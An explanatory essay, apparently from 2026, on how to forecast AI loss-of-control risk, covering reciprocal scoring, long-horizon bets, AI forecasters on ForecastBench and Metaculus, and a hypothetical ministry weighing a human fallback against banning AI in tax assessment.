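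LEAP's catastrophe forecasts need the same caution. The median expert gave a 5% chance by 2050 if AI progress is rapid and 1% if it is slow, but a law to slow AI would not necessarily reduce the danger by four-fifths. Progress might be slow because researchers had hit an obstacle nobody could get past, whereas companies can break a law and the next government can repeal it.

Karger and colleagues suggest asking forecasters for the probability of an outcome as things stand, and then for its probability if the government adopted a policy immediately and nothing else changed. Forecasters then don't have to consider what crisis might have led the government to act. However, no one can score the difference between the two estimates, because no one can observe both situations.

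Another approach is to forecast every combination of the other factors that matter, and to compare cases that differ only in the policy. Ten yes-or-no factors make 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations, which is far too many for a human panel but feasible for an AI system. Alexander reports that at least one company is trying something similar. No studies show how well the approach works, and a forecaster who leaves out an important factor will still get the wrong answer. The Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game, to study how well AI forecasters handle causal questions, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

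Governments can sometimes avoid the difficulty by assigning AI systems at random. If a finance ministry randomly chose which local tax offices received a system, the choice would not depend on how well each office was already doing, and the conditional forecasts would show the system's effect.

### Paying forecasters to predict one another

Organisers can't wait until 2100 to pay people for an accurate forecast. Under reciprocal scoring, they instead divide strong forecasters into two teams that can't communicate, and pay each person more the closer she comes to predicting the other team's median answer. If she expects the other team to work hard at finding the truth, her best guess at their answer is her own best estimate of the truth.

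In June 2021 Karger and colleagues tested this on 1,284 people recruited online. Participants forecast ten outcomes for 30 June, less than four weeks away, such as oil prices, the weather and new COVID-19 cases. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. One group competed for prizes by getting close to the real outcomes, another by getting close to the answers of a superforecaster panel, and the third entered a lottery in which accuracy didn't matter.

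The first two groups did about equally well. Their median scores were 0.53 and 0.52 standard deviations better than the lottery group's average, compared with 0.34 for the lottery group's median. A median can be better than the average because a few very bad forecasts pull the average down. On another measure, which used the whole range each person gave, people rewarded for the real outcome did slightly better.

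This is good evidence that the method makes people try. But the obvious way to guess what superforecasters will say about next month's oil price is to look up today's price, and no similar figure exists for the chance that humans lose control of their governments.

A second experiment, in August 2020, was closer to that kind of problem. Two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 under 13 policies or bundles of policies. The teams ranked the policies by lives saved in 2020 in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.83, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Their combined median forecast for 2020 without any new policy was 280,000 deaths, and almost 379,000 people died. For 2021 they expected about 110,000 deaths, and almost 317,000 people had died that year by late September.

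The forecasters therefore agreed closely about policies but badly underestimated the epidemic. This error doesn't prove their ranking of the policies wrong, and later research supported parts of it, such as the small benefit of banning only gatherings of more than 50 people. However, the teams rated a three-week stay-at-home order as the best single policy, and several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders. The order in the experiment was stricter than most real ones, which may explain part of the difference.

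The main objection to reciprocal scoring is that it rewards agreement, whether or not the shared answer is true. Karger and colleagues illustrate this with three people who must say how many will die in pandemics over the next century. If all three lazily answer zero, they all collect the prize, and none of them gains by doing the research alone. The researchers propose including at least one person whom the others know to be conscientious, so that they would have to work as hard as she does to match her answer.

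Rewarding forecasters for matching another team's median discourages laziness better than it corrects a bias that everyone shares. A forecaster who puts the chance of AI takeover at 20% but expects the other team's median to be 2% earns most by reporting 2%. This could easily happen, since superforecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. In the COVID-19 experiment, seven of the 19 people who completed a follow-up survey said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, though the differences averaged only 15%. LEAP's plan to have a panel vote in 2030 is less vulnerable to shared bias, because the voters will have seen what happened.

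### Bets and public records

A bet costs people money if they are wrong. The wager between Moll and MacAskill's side shows that people with opposing views of growth can agree on terms, but it runs only until 2033. Longer bets become expensive because the money could have been earning interest elsewhere.

Traders have less reason to correct a prediction market's price when a contract takes years to pay out, because they could earn interest on their money elsewhere. At 4% a year, a dollar grows to $1.48 in ten years. Suppose a market sells one contract that pays $1 in 2036 if humans have lost control and another that pays $1 if they haven't. A trader who puts the chance at 10% would pay at most 10 / 1.48, or about 7 cents, for the first and 90 / 1.48, or about 61 cents, for the second. If the two prices add up to a dollar, she has no reason to buy either while the first costs between 7 and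 39 cents. The first could therefore trade at 30 cents, implying a 30% chance of losing control, for years before she had a reason to bet against it. Paying interest on traders' stakes would reduce the problem.

A bet on catastrophe poses a different problem, since the winner may be dead or have no use for money. The sceptic can solve this by paying first. Suppose he gives the worried person $1,000 now, and the worried person promises to repay a larger sum in 2036 if humans are still in control. With interest at 4%, a sceptic who gives loss of control a 1% chance would want at least $1,495 back. A worried person who gives it a 20% chance would promise up to $1,850, so any sum in between suits both.

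In 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky bet on whether AI would end the world by 2030. Caplan paid $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if it hasn't. These terms are equivalent to a loan at about 5.5% annual interest above inflation. The bet is weak evidence of how likely Yudkowsky thought this outcome was, because someone who wasn't worried about AI might accept the same terms just to borrow the money.

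People can also risk their reputations by publishing their forecasts and saying when they change their minds. In 2025 de Neufville wrote that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. A year later he said that they had come close, and that he had been wrong to think forecasting relied heavily on judgment people gain from experience. He now thinks people often use such judgment only because a full analysis would take too long.

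*Hurtling through 2026* (2026) covers five areas of AI, including mathematics and video. In each area, the author gave AI about an 80% chance of managing one task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of managing a harder one, then published the status of all ten tasks in August. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) keeps a record for people who don't keep their own, by linking archived news reports to the dated claims they bear on.

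A record of a forecaster's revisions can reveal a mistake that no single score would. She shouldn't be able to predict the direction of her next revision, because if she expects to move her date earlier next year, she should move it now. A forecaster who has moved her date for AGI earlier five years in a row has probably reacted too little to new evidence each time.

### AI systems as forecasters

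AI systems reached the level of top human forecasters on short-range questions in 2026, sooner than some good forecasters had expected. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reports that Nate Silver thought it would take 10 to 15 years and Tyler Cowen one or two. Superforecasters were still ahead in the paper's October 2025 results.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares the accuracy of human and AI forecasters. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, explains that a perfect forecaster scores 100 on its scale and someone who always says 50% scores 50. Superforecasters score 68.9, the best specialised AI systems 68.8, and ordinary people 62.8. Someone would score 68.9 by giving a probability of 68.9% to every event that happened and 31.1% to every event that didn't, which is equivalent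 to a Brier score of about 0.10.

In July the Forecasting Research Institute could not statistically distinguish several AI systems from superforecasters. For the leading system, from the company Cassi AI, the *p*-value was 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap in accuracy at least as large as the observed one in 41% of tests. The result is compatible with equal skill but doesn't prove it.

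Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the comparison. The superforecasters answered in July 2024, mostly alone and with little chance to revise. The AI systems answered newer questions, so the institute has to adjust for the difference between the two sets. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the result, but the institute itself warns that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned a new superforecaster round for the autumn.

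Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy prediction markets. On some questions, ForecastBench shows them the current market price, and the forecasts of GPT-4.5, an earlier model, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that by 11 August no forecaster on ForecastBench had clearly beaten the price it was given, after correcting for the number of forecasters tested (527). Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. Matching superforecasters on questions that come with a market price may therefore mean little more than matching the market.

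Metaculus avoids relying on old human answers by having ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems, or bots, answer the same questions in the same season. It hides the professionals' forecasts so that the bots can't copy them. For an event that happens, the bots' score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probability to the professionals'. The last column below converts the average score into how much less probability the bots gave to what happened than the professionals did.

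| Season | Bots' average score | Probability given to the outcome, compared with professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 11% less |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 9% less |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 16% less |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 18% less |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1.2% less |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% less |

Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* gives a 95% confidence interval of −4.87 to 2.37 for the gap between bots and professionals on 99 questions, so the bots could have been somewhat worse than the professionals or slightly better. The summer gap was smaller, with a *p*-value of 0.935. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports that professionals had more of a lead individually, taking the top four places and six of the top ten on a summer leaderboard that ranked everyone separately.

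These results are also becoming an early indicator of whether AI will far surpass people in other fields. Kapoor and Narayanan predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because much of what happens is due to chance and people are already near the limit. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander expects a decisive answer by about mid-2028. If AI stops improving near the human level, that will support Kapoor and Narayanan's view that human ability is close to the ceiling in many fields. If it goes far beyond that level, the case for superhuman AI in other fields will be stronger. Either result would be evidence about AI's capability, not about who will govern.

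Forecasting whether AI will take over by 2036 is the kind of task at which AI forecasting systems have shown the least ability. Policymakers want conditional forecasts. About a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on those than on ordinary questions. Experts who spoke to Alexander thought the systems had improved but were still behind the best superforecasters.

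Forecasters also have trouble predicting AI progress. Earlier this summer, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2026, and AI solved one in September. Metaculus instructs its own bots to favour the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time". The same habit probably led superforecasters to underestimate AI.

So far, people can only compare the systems' forecasts for distant dates with other forecasts. Alexander asked two of the systems for the chance that colds in the US would halve by 2040. Their estimates were 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster's was 5 to 10%. The 7% estimate took five minutes and cost $8. As with reciprocal scoring, the agreement is encouraging but is not evidence that the answer is right. The same systems put the chance of a US–China treaty to slow AI, enforced through checks on data centres,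 at 1% and 2.2%. Alexander, whose political allies are working for such a treaty, remained hopeful because he thought the question was too unlike the ones on which the systems had proved accurate, though he admitted that it was convenient for him to stop trusting them at this point.

### Making a decision without choosing a date

A government can act before it knows whether the forecasters who expect fast change or those who expect slow change are right. It can work out how likely the danger would have to be to justify each policy, and then see which policies are justified at most of the probabilities that informed people give.

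A hypothetical finance ministry is about to hand its tax assessments to AI. It estimates that losing control of the system would cost the country $10 billion. It could keep a fallback, with enough trained assessors, records that people can read and one week a year of working without AI. This would cost $200 million over ten years and halve the damage. Or it could ban AI from assessments, which would give up $2 billion in savings but avoid the damage entirely.

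| Chance of losing control by 2036 | Net benefit of the fallback | Net benefit of the ban |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −$150 million | −$1.9 billion |
| 10% | $300 million | −$1 billion |
| 50% | $2.3 billion | $3 billion |

The fallback is worth adopting if the probability of the danger is above 4%, so an official who puts it at 10% and one who puts it at 50% can both vote for it. They would still disagree about the ban, which is better than the fallback only above 36%. An official who puts the probability at 1% would reject both policies, and she might also dispute the $10 billion figure, so this method reduces disagreement but does not always resolve it.

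The fallback also lets the ministry wait for better evidence. Suppose it starts at 10%, and in 2030 another government tries to withdraw an AI system and finds that it can't. Using the probabilities in the earlier table, the ministry would raise its estimate to 40%, and the ban would become the better choice if the costs hadn't changed. If the ministry had dismissed its assessors in 2027, it might no longer be able to choose the ban.

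Much the same reasoning applies to dates. If training a new assessor takes five years and the forecasts for losing control range from 2032 to 2060, the ministry has to start training by 2027 to be ready for the earliest date. If the later forecasts are right, it will have paid $20 million a year for a precaution it didn't need yet.

A single probability wouldn't have been enough to make this plan. De Neufville argues that decision makers also need to know why an outcome is likely and what would make it more or less so, and that AI forecasters could help by exploring many alternatives using few resources. Harford worries that officials who only receive the answers would miss out on working through possible futures together, which is often more useful than the final number. The ministry could ask an AI system how likely the ministry's fallback is to fail, but staff would probably learn more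 from the week without AI.
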